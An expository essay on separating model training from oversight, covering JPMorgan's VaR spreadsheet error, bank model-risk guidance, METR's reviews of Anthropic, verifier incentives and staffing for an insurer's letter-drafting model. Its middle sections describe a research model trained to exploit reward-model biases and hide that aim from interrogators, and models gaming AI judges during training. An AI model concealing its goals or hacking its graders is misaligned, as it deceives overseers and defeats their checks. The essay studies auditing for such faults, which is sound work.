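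The bank's management task force investigated what had happened, as did the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The Senate investigators found that the man who operated the model had also developed it, at the request of the portfolio's manager, according to a passage quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Parts of the model were flawed and untested, and someone had to load important trading data by hand every day.

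The task force partly blamed a formula in a spreadsheet, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average:

change = (new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates

The formula divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the difference is 10 and the average is 105, so the change should be about 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halved every measured change and made the market seem calmer than it was.

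The formula may not have caused the whole fall in VaR. JPMorgan Chase said in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that it had temporarily raised its firmwide limit because it expected the new model to produce a lower figure. The bank later went back to the old model, which put the office's average VaR for the first quarter at $129 million, almost twice the figure the bank had first reported.

### Why the review didn't stop it

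JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group, which the bank described as independent. This group approved the model in late January, so on paper the developer didn't approve his own work.

According to the task force's January 2013 report, the reviewers noticed that the spreadsheet process was manual and prone to error, and approved the model along with a plan to automate the process. Nobody checked whether the automation had happened. The task force also found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing, and it saw some evidence that they had hurried because the investment office was pressing for approval.

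The reviewers therefore had enough competence to recognise the general danger and apparently enough authority to refuse. Their incentives are more doubtful because, although they hadn't built the model, colleagues who were over their risk limit wanted an answer quickly. Separate reporting lines may keep a reviewer from becoming attached to a model without protecting her from that sort of pressure.

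More back-testing could have exposed an error of this size without anyone opening the spreadsheet. If a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 5 days in 100. If the model reports half the correct VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 21 days in 100. A reviewer could have run this test on earlier market data before approving the model, if the bank had the necessary records.

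The error was also a slip rather than a mistaken belief, because the developer had meant to use the average. It was more like the proofreading students' "student like" than the handler's rule about leaks. Almost any second person who compared the formula with its description could have caught it, and so could the developer after a break.

The office wanted a lower VaR and the bank expected one, so the fall in January looked like confirmation that the model worked, which probably made the error harder to notice. Common Dreams (2013) suggests a less innocent explanation, that the bank may have adopted models that would hide the size of its bets from regulators. The wrong formula looks accidental, but people may be slow to investigate an error that gives them the answer they want.

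It is also uncertain how much a better review would have saved, because managers who ignored other warnings might have ignored a correct VaR too. Senate investigators found that the office's managers regularly heard about breaches of its risk limits, but that the breaches led to no in-depth review or immediate cut in risk. According to Insider Monkey, another of the bank's models indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total, but an important risk manager dismissed it.

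### The evidence for separate validation

The Federal Reserve and OCC based the 2011 guidance on supervisory and industry experience and cited no study showing that independent validators improve models. Their argument about incentives is plausible, but a bank can't use it to estimate how many more faults a validator will find than the developer would.

JPMorgan's losses can't settle this either. Famous cases will mostly be failures, because when a review stops a bad model, there is no multibillion-dollar loss for the Senate to investigate. The bank also didn't have a second developer and a validator check the same model separately, so the case can't show which of them would have caught more errors.

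Banks may already have some of the necessary data. Under the 2011 guidance, they were supposed to list each model with the names of the people who developed and validated it and the dates of the work. A bank could use this list to check whether models whose developers did some of the validation performed worse in later back-tests. The comparison would be unfair if developers mostly helped validate simple models, which are less likely to fail anyway.

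A better test would plant the same faults in copies of several models. For each model, the bank could give one copy to its developer, another to a developer who hadn't worked on it and a third to a validator. The bank should count how many faults each person finds and, separately, how many it then fixes. At JPMorgan, a count of problems found would have included the manual spreadsheets, even though the bank kept using them.

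### What applies to AI models now

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

| Question | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
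|---|---|---|
| Who should validate a model? | Generally people who neither built nor use it | People with enough expertise, independence and standing |
| How often should a bank review it? | At least once a year | It depends on the model |
| Can a bank use it before validation is complete? | Yes, if limits such as missing data prevent validation, with other controls | Yes, for reasons such as an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
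| What about spreadsheets? | They are particularly prone to model risk | Simple spreadsheet arithmetic isn't a model |
| What about generative AI and AI agents? | No specific provision | Outside the guidance |

The regulators kept effective challenge in the new text but removed the explicit statement that validators should generally not be developers or users. They now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its staff.

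JPMorgan's experience gives some support to dropping the explicit separation, since the bank's reviewers were separate but too accommodating. However, an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether a developer validated her own model, but has to go through the work to judge its rigour. A bank that wants to save money could easily describe a developer's own checks as rigorous, so dropping the separation seems a poor response to JPMorgan's weak review.

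The exclusion of simple arithmetic probably wouldn't exempt JPMorgan's VaR model, because the model was based on statistical theory. But the error was in a line of simple arithmetic in it, so a bank would be unwise to leave such calculations out of its checks.

An AI system that only scores loan applications still falls under the guidance. A footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for generative AI and agents through its own risk management. The bulletin that announced the change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), adds that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. Meanwhile, examiners were asking banks about AI governance, vendors and kill switches, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

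On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). (Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for technologies it used to call artificial intelligence.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation and more direct human oversight. It judges risk by what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, rather than by how advanced the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

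That is a sensible way to decide where validators should spend their time, but it gives a bank no guidance on who the validators should be. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

Many banks will buy their AI models from other companies. These banks' validators will have played no part in building the models, but the vendors may not show them the code or training data. The 2011 guidance advised such banks to rely more on comparisons with other models and on varying the inputs to see how the outputs change. Under the 2026 version, banks should still validate vendors' models and evaluate any customisations they make.

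If a bank customises a vendor's model using one employee's ratings, she becomes one of the model's trainers. The vendor's testing won't cover what her ratings changed, and if the model is generative, the bank largely has to decide for itself whether she may validate it.

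## Investigators and reviewers who did not train the model

A bank's validator who can't see how a vendor trained its model may miss faults that an insider would find. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how well outsiders could investigate a model by running an "auditing game". One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

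The hidden objective works like a seeded error, so the organisers can tell whether an investigator has found it.

### A model trained to keep a secret

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it for anyone to investigate. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films or add needless decimal places to numbers.

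The researchers then had the model write several answers to each prompt and used DPO to favour the answers that exploited the most biases. They left five biases out of this stage, and the model learned to exploit those too. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits.

Finally, the researchers trained the model to hide this aim. Claude, Anthropic's model, played an interrogator trying to get a confession, and the researchers used DPO again to favour replies that did not reveal the aim. The table shows how well different kinds of access worked after this training.

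| What the investigator can do | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the model | Claude questions it over three turns, 100 times | Almost no confessions |
| Write the start of the model's replies as well | The same | Almost no confessions |
| Make the model continue other kinds of text | It writes the user's side of a chat, or completes a sentence about an assistant's odd behaviour, 100 times each | Almost nothing revealed |
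| See the model's internal activity | Look for patterns that are most active on the training prompts | One pattern appeared where the model exploited a bias |

All the methods in the first three rows had worked before the model learned to hide its aim. Claude's questioning then stopped working, as expected, because the model had trained against it. The methods in the third row also failed, even though the model hadn't trained against them. An insurer that wants a test its model hasn't learned to pass may therefore need a different kind of test, not just new questions.

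The methods in the third row had worked better on the original model. Having it write the user's side revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a sentence did so in 11.4%. At those rates, an investigator would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, and she would also have to recognise it.

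A method that works 1.2% of the time will fail on all 100 samples about 30% of the time, so the replication doesn't show that its model resisted that method better than the original did. For the sentence method, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that became active when the model recommended a film, urged people to vote or added pointless decimals. They didn't have investigators try this method, so they don't know whether it would have led anyone to the objective.

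An outsider might not have identified the feature. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, while an outsider would have seen a feature that normally responds to chemistry and technology. The researchers also found it using prompts from the model's training data, which an outsider might not have.

### Giving a stranger the trainer's knowledge

An outsider might learn more from the training data than from the model's internal activity, because anyone who could search the synthetic documents would find the biases described in plain English.

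At the insurer, the equivalent is the record of the claims handler's rankings. Suppose she ranked drafts for 60 slow-leak claims and put a refusal first every time. Someone who knows the policy could spot the problem just by reading the rankings, even if the handler read the same list and saw nothing wrong.

Some of what the trainer knows is in files that the company can give to someone else, which weakens the case for keeping her as overseer. The rest, such as which rankings she was unsure about, is lost unless she writes it down or remains available to answer questions.

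The auditing game can't show whether trainers or outsiders are better at finding faults, because the trainers planted the fault. In a fairer version, a third party would secretly add bad examples to the training data. The trainers and an outside team could then both look for the resulting fault, with the same files and time.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Outsiders can also check a developer's judgements about its models, such as Anthropic's judgement of how much AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up, which Cotra (2026) summarises as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than, for example, growth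 in computing power.

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

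METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

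The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the true factor follows a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that it is above 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is therefore misleading, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's staff had noticed the doubt and written it down, so this wasn't a blind spot like the handler's. METR could point out the difference because it had access to the private version and permission to discuss it. Even a brilliant reviewer with only the public report would have missed it.

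### The evidence for a factor of two

METR also made its own estimate. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

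Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The published benchmark analysis gives these figures:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
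| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

These figures aren't enough to tell whether the factor is above or below two, so the team's conclusion depends heavily on evidence it couldn't publish. The same is true of the threshold's other condition. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

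METR has been wary of what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

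Twelve times sounds like boasting when the company as a whole is moving twice as fast, but Cotra shows that the two could be consistent. Models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally,

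speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now because the easiest ideas have already been found. The model is very simple, and its agreement with an emoji poll may be luck. But it shows how an outsider could mistake an honest report for bias by comparing it with the wrong number.

### The best-informed review is the hardest to check

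Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

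Earlier in the autumn, METR (2026) assessed a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, without seeing the data behind that part.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
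|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Redact it or veto publication | No redactions |
| Research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

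Anthropic had more power over the October review, which it could have blocked completely, but it removed nothing, probably because a review based on one document contained few secrets. As evaluators see more, they learn more that a company wants to keep from its rivals, so the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress should also see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

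Byrne has a good point. The danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a committee in confidence. Still, politicians may struggle to judge whether METR interpreted training metrics correctly. A second group of evaluators with the same access would be a better check, particularly if it reached its own estimate before reading METR's.

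In September, Cotra (2026) objected to relying on evaluators' private judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors can keep a client's files confidential because they check the accounts against shared standards. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and readers would have no way to tell who was right.

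Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude might well spot a gap in the argument, but the assessment is about Claude models, and the model in the auditing game shows that a developer can't count on a model to reveal its own hidden aims. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was also writing most of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, so the models now do both building and checking too.

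### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

However, METR depends on Anthropic for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding an unfavourable finding. But an evaluator that can examine only what the company allows is a weak check on anything the company wants to hide.

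Job prospects can also influence outside reviewers. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which seems a reasonable response in a field with so few experts.

Several US proposals would have developers hire their evaluators. The state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, criticises these plans because developers would typically both choose and pay the verifiers.

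| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California | SB 813 would have let certified developers earn protection from some lawsuits | Failed |
| Connecticut | A pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them | Law |
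| Virginia | A state commission will study the idea | Under study |

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to keep their standards current. They can also point out that the state would hold verifiers to account through their licences.

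Whether that is enough depends on how often the state would catch a lenient verifier. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $2 million a year and would probably stay for five years, so refusing a certificate puts $10 million at risk. If the verifier's licence is worth $40 million, leniency is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 25%. Serious AI accidents may be so rare that a bad certificate usually goes unnoticed. The state could catch more bad certificates by rechecking a random sample, but it would need some of the expertise that supporters say it lacks.

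Competition among verifiers could also make them either stricter or more lenient. If judges and customers can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, developers have a reason to pay for a strict one. If every certificate brings the same legal benefit, developers will probably prefer the verifier that is cheapest and easiest to satisfy.

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money when judging a developer's safety. If an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage and overlooks a fault that adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, the mistake costs it an average of $20 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to look for the fault even though disasters are rare.

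But the insurer only has an incentive to account for damage up to the limit of its cover. If the disaster would do $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear only 2% of it. Developers would also still choose their insurers, and an insurer that sincerely underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price. Insurance gives the assessor a better motive, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that the developer and insurer share.

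Another option is to have developers pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the evaluators. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but the regulator would also need the legal power to guarantee access. METR's experience suggests that access matters at least as much as the fee. Research on accountants mostly found no link between extra fees and worse audits, but those auditors didn't have to negotiate with the client over which evidence they could use.

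### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, assess for themselves whether the systems meet the Act's requirements (Article 43). That procedure does not bar the people who trained a system from assessing it.

The EU AI Act separates trainers from assessors only when an outside "notified body" does the assessment, as can happen with biometric systems. The body's staff who carry out the assessment can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems (Article 31).

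The EU AI Act doesn't separate trainers from everyday overseers. Companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). If the handler's system counted as high-risk, her months of rating drafts would help her meet that requirement.

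## How an AI project can divide training from oversight

Since the EU AI Act leaves open whether a trainer may also be the everyday overseer, the insurer has to decide for itself how to separate the two jobs. Computer security has the most exact vocabulary for this. Separation of duties is a rule that no one may both do a task and approve it, and offices used it to prevent fraud long before they had computers. A clerk who can both create and approve a purchase order can pay himself. If someone else has to approve it, he needs an accomplice, who may report him.

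According to Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997), Clark and Wilson's 1987 rules for commercial computer systems made separation of duties one of the two main defences against fraud and error. Clark and Wilson wanted companies to split each process into steps and give each step to a different person. They also suggested choosing those people at random, so that two conspirators could work together only by chance. The person who certified a program for use was not supposed to run it.

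A rule against fraud works because conspiracies are risky. But two handlers can both misread the leak clause without conspiring, so the insurer also has to ask whether the second person is likely to read it correctly.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, one person may never hold both roles. At the insurer, no one who rated drafts could ever approve letters. Simon and Zurko consider this too rigid for most organisations, where people often have good reasons to do both jobs.

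Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles under certain conditions. The loosest version only forbids using both at the same time. The claims handler, who rates drafts in spring and approves letters in autumn, already complies. A stricter version forbids anyone from acting twice on the same item. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a clerk who prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor who approves it and another clerk who issues the cheque. The first clerk may issue cheques for other people's vouchers, but not for his own.

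Clark and Wilson thought this would be hard to build into software. Sandhu's solution was to list on each voucher the people who had already handled it, so the computer could block anyone who tried to act twice. Nash and Poland describe a widely used commercial product that enforced a sensible form of separation even though it broke Clark and Wilson's rules.

The rule's effect on an AI system depends on what counts as an item. If the item is a draft, the rule does almost nothing, because every letter the handler approves in autumn is new to her. Sandhu distinguishes a voucher, which goes through a few steps and disappears, from the account it draws on, which lasts for years and may take hundreds of entries. He writes that requiring a different person for every entry "will paralyze the organization". He would instead stop supervisors from approving cheques on accounts they had created.

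An insurer that uses a model to draft letters can divide training from oversight by barring people from approving letters from a model that learned from their work. To enforce this rule, the insurer has to keep a list, for each version of the model, of everyone whose ratings, corrections or instructions went into it.

### Five people and one claims model

Suppose engineers at a supplier train an insurer's model, and the insurer has five people for everything else. The model drafts 100 letters a day and each takes four minutes to check, so checking them all takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day.

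| Person | Job | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The handler | Ranks drafts and writes example letters | Can't approve letters from a model that learned from her |
| A second handler | Does the same, without seeing the first handler's rankings | The same |
| A policy specialist | Sets the standard, meaning the written rules for a good letter | Can't approve letters |
| The overseer | Approves, edits or rejects each letter | Doesn't supply training data |
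| The claims manager | Decides whether to release a new version, and can withdraw it | Doesn't rate drafts |

The policy specialist is also a trainer, because both handlers rank drafts by her rules. If those rules are wrong about slow leaks, an overseer who uses them will make the same mistake as the model. So the overseer should check letters against the policy itself. Before any rating begins, someone who didn't help write the rules, such as the company's lawyer, should also compare the rules with the policy.

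The claims manager's job resembles what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The manager may be under pressure to clear a backlog, so the overseer should have the power to delay a release, a power OpenAI's testers lacked.

Covering for holidays is harder in a team of five than in a team of fifty. Sandhu would let a supervisor fill in for a clerk at lunchtime, as long as the supervisor didn't then approve a voucher he had handled as clerk. By the same logic, the claims manager can cover for the overseer but the two handlers can't, though they can still approve letters that people wrote.

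### Four places to draw the line

The staffing plan above assigns training and approval to different people. The insurer could also divide the roles by type of claim, so that one handler trains the model on storm claims and approves letters about leaks, while her colleague does the reverse. Or it could have another team, such as compliance, or an outside firm approve the letters.

| Separation | What it removes | What it costs | What it leaves |
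|---|---|---|---|
| By item | A trainer's approval of the decisions she taught directly | A rota and good records | Her attachment to the model, and habits that spread from one kind of claim to another |
| By person | Her attachment and her personal blind spots | Less flexible staffing, and some of her knowledge | Beliefs that colleagues share |
| By team | Some of the loyalty to colleagues and pressure from a shared manager | Delays, and less experience with claims | Company-wide beliefs and commercial pressure |
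| By outside body | Loyalty to the company and beliefs peculiar to it | Fees, and work to arrange access | Beliefs common in the trade, and the wish to be hired again |

Separating training from oversight by item is weaker than it looks. If the handler trusts letters that cite clause numbers, a model she trained on storm claims may cite them in leak letters too. Under this plan she reviews those leak letters herself, and her colleague would review them only if the insurer assigned them to her colleague.

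Assigning training and oversight to different people needn't take many more hours, because someone has to read the letters anyway. At £30 an hour, checking 25,000 letters a year costs about £50,000 whoever does it. The extra expense is in teaching a second person the work and arranging cover. At £10 a letter, an outside firm would charge £250,000 to check them all, or £10,000 to check a random sample of 1,000.

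For a staff of five, I would separate by person and buy the outside sample. A company with only two people may have to separate by item. Simon and Zurko mention that the instructions for one security device suggested small companies could share roles it normally kept apart, but this was a practical concession, not evidence that sharing was safe.

### When verdicts go back into training

Engineers would like to train the model on the overseer's corrections. Once they do, she is also a trainer, and she may approve a larger share of the letters whether or not they have improved.

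*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows this happening with AI judges. Small models practised school maths problems and earned a reward whenever a judge accepted their answer. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. (Rewarding truly correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by only 5.4 points, so there was little room for improvement.) Someone watching only the acceptance rate would have thought the training was a great success. A human overseer might notice that something was wrong, which a fixed AI judge can't do.

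The cleanest remedy is a held-out overseer, whose verdicts never go into training. If she finds that the model wrongly refuses leak claims, she could report the fault to the policy specialist, who would look up the rule and have the handlers write new examples. Some of her judgement would still reach the model this way, so someone else should check the next version's leak letters.

Engineers can also fit a model to the overseer without training on any of her verdicts. If they show her 20 versions and release the one she rejects least often, they have selected for faults she doesn't notice. She should therefore see only the version they intend to release.

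An option that takes less work is to train on most of the overseer's verdicts and reserve a random fifth for testing. The insurer would then be testing on new letters judged by the same person. If she wrongly approves leak refusals in the verdicts used for training, she will do it in the reserved ones too. It would be better to have a different person judge a fifth of the letters, which is the idea behind disjoint annotator splits. At 20 letters a day, that person would need 80 minutes.

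The insurer could instead train on all the overseer's corrections and replace her before the next release, but each release would then need a new overseer. In a staff of five with three trainers, only the claims manager would be left to take over, and the release after that would need someone from outside. Former trainers could serve as overseers only once no model in use had learned from them.

Even a judge who took no part in training may share the weakness that training exploited. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) offers some reassurance, because it repeated its scoring with a different AI judge and the same training method had the highest average. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against one AI judge could also earn undeserved high marks from others.

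### Keeping the trainer as a witness

If a project removes the trainer from approvals, it wastes what she knows about the model unless she stays available to explain it, as an audit partner can after rotating off a client's audit.

Before the overseer starts work, the handler could write a page of facts to help her decide where to look. The handler might note that she ranked only a dozen flood claims, that she was unsure about claims involving lodgers, and that the rule on offering a phone call changed halfway through. She should withhold her opinions about particular letters until the overseer has recorded her own verdicts, because those opinions could influence the overseer as the partner's opinion influenced the auditors in Wilks's experiment.

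I would also let the handler object to a letter, but not approve one. Her approval adds little when the model learned from her, but an objection is more informative because she has noticed a fault despite any attachment to the model or habits she shares with it.

In the example with 100 bad drafts, the handler alone let through 40, and a stranger who missed half of each kind let through 50. If both read every letter and either can stop it, the stranger should catch about half of what the handler misses, so only about 20 go out, assuming their misses are independent within each kind of claim. A second reading doubles the time, so the insurer might do it only for refusals of large claims.

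### A test with seeded errors

A company can't tell from an organisation chart whether its new arrangement catches more errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of assessing oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that the overseer has been trained and has a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

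The insurer could do the latter with seeded errors. Suppose it mixes 240 wrong letters with good ones and assigns them all at random. The two handlers receive 120 of the wrong letters and catch 78. The overseer and the claims manager, who haven't trained the model, receive the other 120 and catch 96.

trainers: 78 / 120 = 65%

strangers: 96 / 120 = 80%

standard error of the gap = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 120 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 120) = 0.057, or 5.7 points

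95% interval = 15 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or about 4 to 26 points

The trainers' false approval rate is 35% and the strangers' is 20%. If 2% of the insurer's 25,000 letters a year are wrong, trainers would let through 175 of the 500 wrong letters and strangers 100. The interval for the difference is about 20 to 130 letters a year.

This interval treats all 240 verdicts as independent, but they came from only four people. If individual catch rates normally vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for trainers and strangers in general widens to roughly −7 to 37. The manager may just be a better reader than the handlers. The result is still useful for deciding which of these four people should approve letters, but it is weak evidence that training the model caused the gap. The swap proposed for Anna and Ben, in which each reviews both their own model and someone else's, would better separate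 the effect of training from differences in reading skill.

Random assignment matters because some errors are harder to catch than others. If everyone caught half of the leak errors and 90% of the rest, but the trainers happened to receive 75 leak errors and the strangers 30, the trainers would catch 78 errors and the strangers 96. This would be the same result as before, even though the two groups were equally able.

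The errors also have to resemble real ones. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted mistakes and hazards, hospital staff dealt correctly with a median of 6 out of 8. Although 95% drew up the right volume of the drug, only 55% noticed a documented allergy. Staff would have looked much safer if the test had mostly checked volumes than if it had mostly checked allergies.

At the insurer, wrong names and policy numbers are easy to plant, but trainers and strangers will probably catch them equally often. So the test should mostly use errors the model actually made, including refusals that customers overturned on appeal. It still can't include kinds of error that nobody has recognised.

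Choosing how many errors to plant is harder. People who search for rare things tend to miss them, as Cymek explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024). Airports therefore add fake threats to some baggage scans to help screeners detect real ones. If 20% of the test letters are wrong, the insurer's staff may search harder than they do on an ordinary day, when 2% of letters are wrong. Planting a few errors every week would give a more realistic result than one big test, and might keep staff alert. The software would have to stop any letter with a planted error from reaching a customer.

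Finally, the insurer has to count the good letters that people reject, because someone who rejects everything catches all 120 errors. If the strangers also rejected 10 percentage points more of the good letters than the trainers did, using strangers would mean 75 fewer wrong letters but about 2,450 more unnecessary rejections a year.

### When each checker relies on the other

Adding a checker can make both people less careful. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated process alone or with a partner. Those who shared the job and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. The insurer could easily give such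 feedback by telling each checker how many seeded errors she caught.

Whether the second checker can see the first one's work also matters. Cymek had people search images for a hidden letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. When second inspectors couldn't see the first inspector's marks, they showed no sign of slacking. In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner, and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors.

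That isn't clear evidence of slacking, because people working alone took 7.6 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from the second inspectors' time. When the marks stopped appearing in the last part of the experiment, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. So a second reader who can see the first one's verdict may still be worth having, though each group had only about 20 people.

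*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of working in pairs. Among the 198 participants, those who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than those who checked together.

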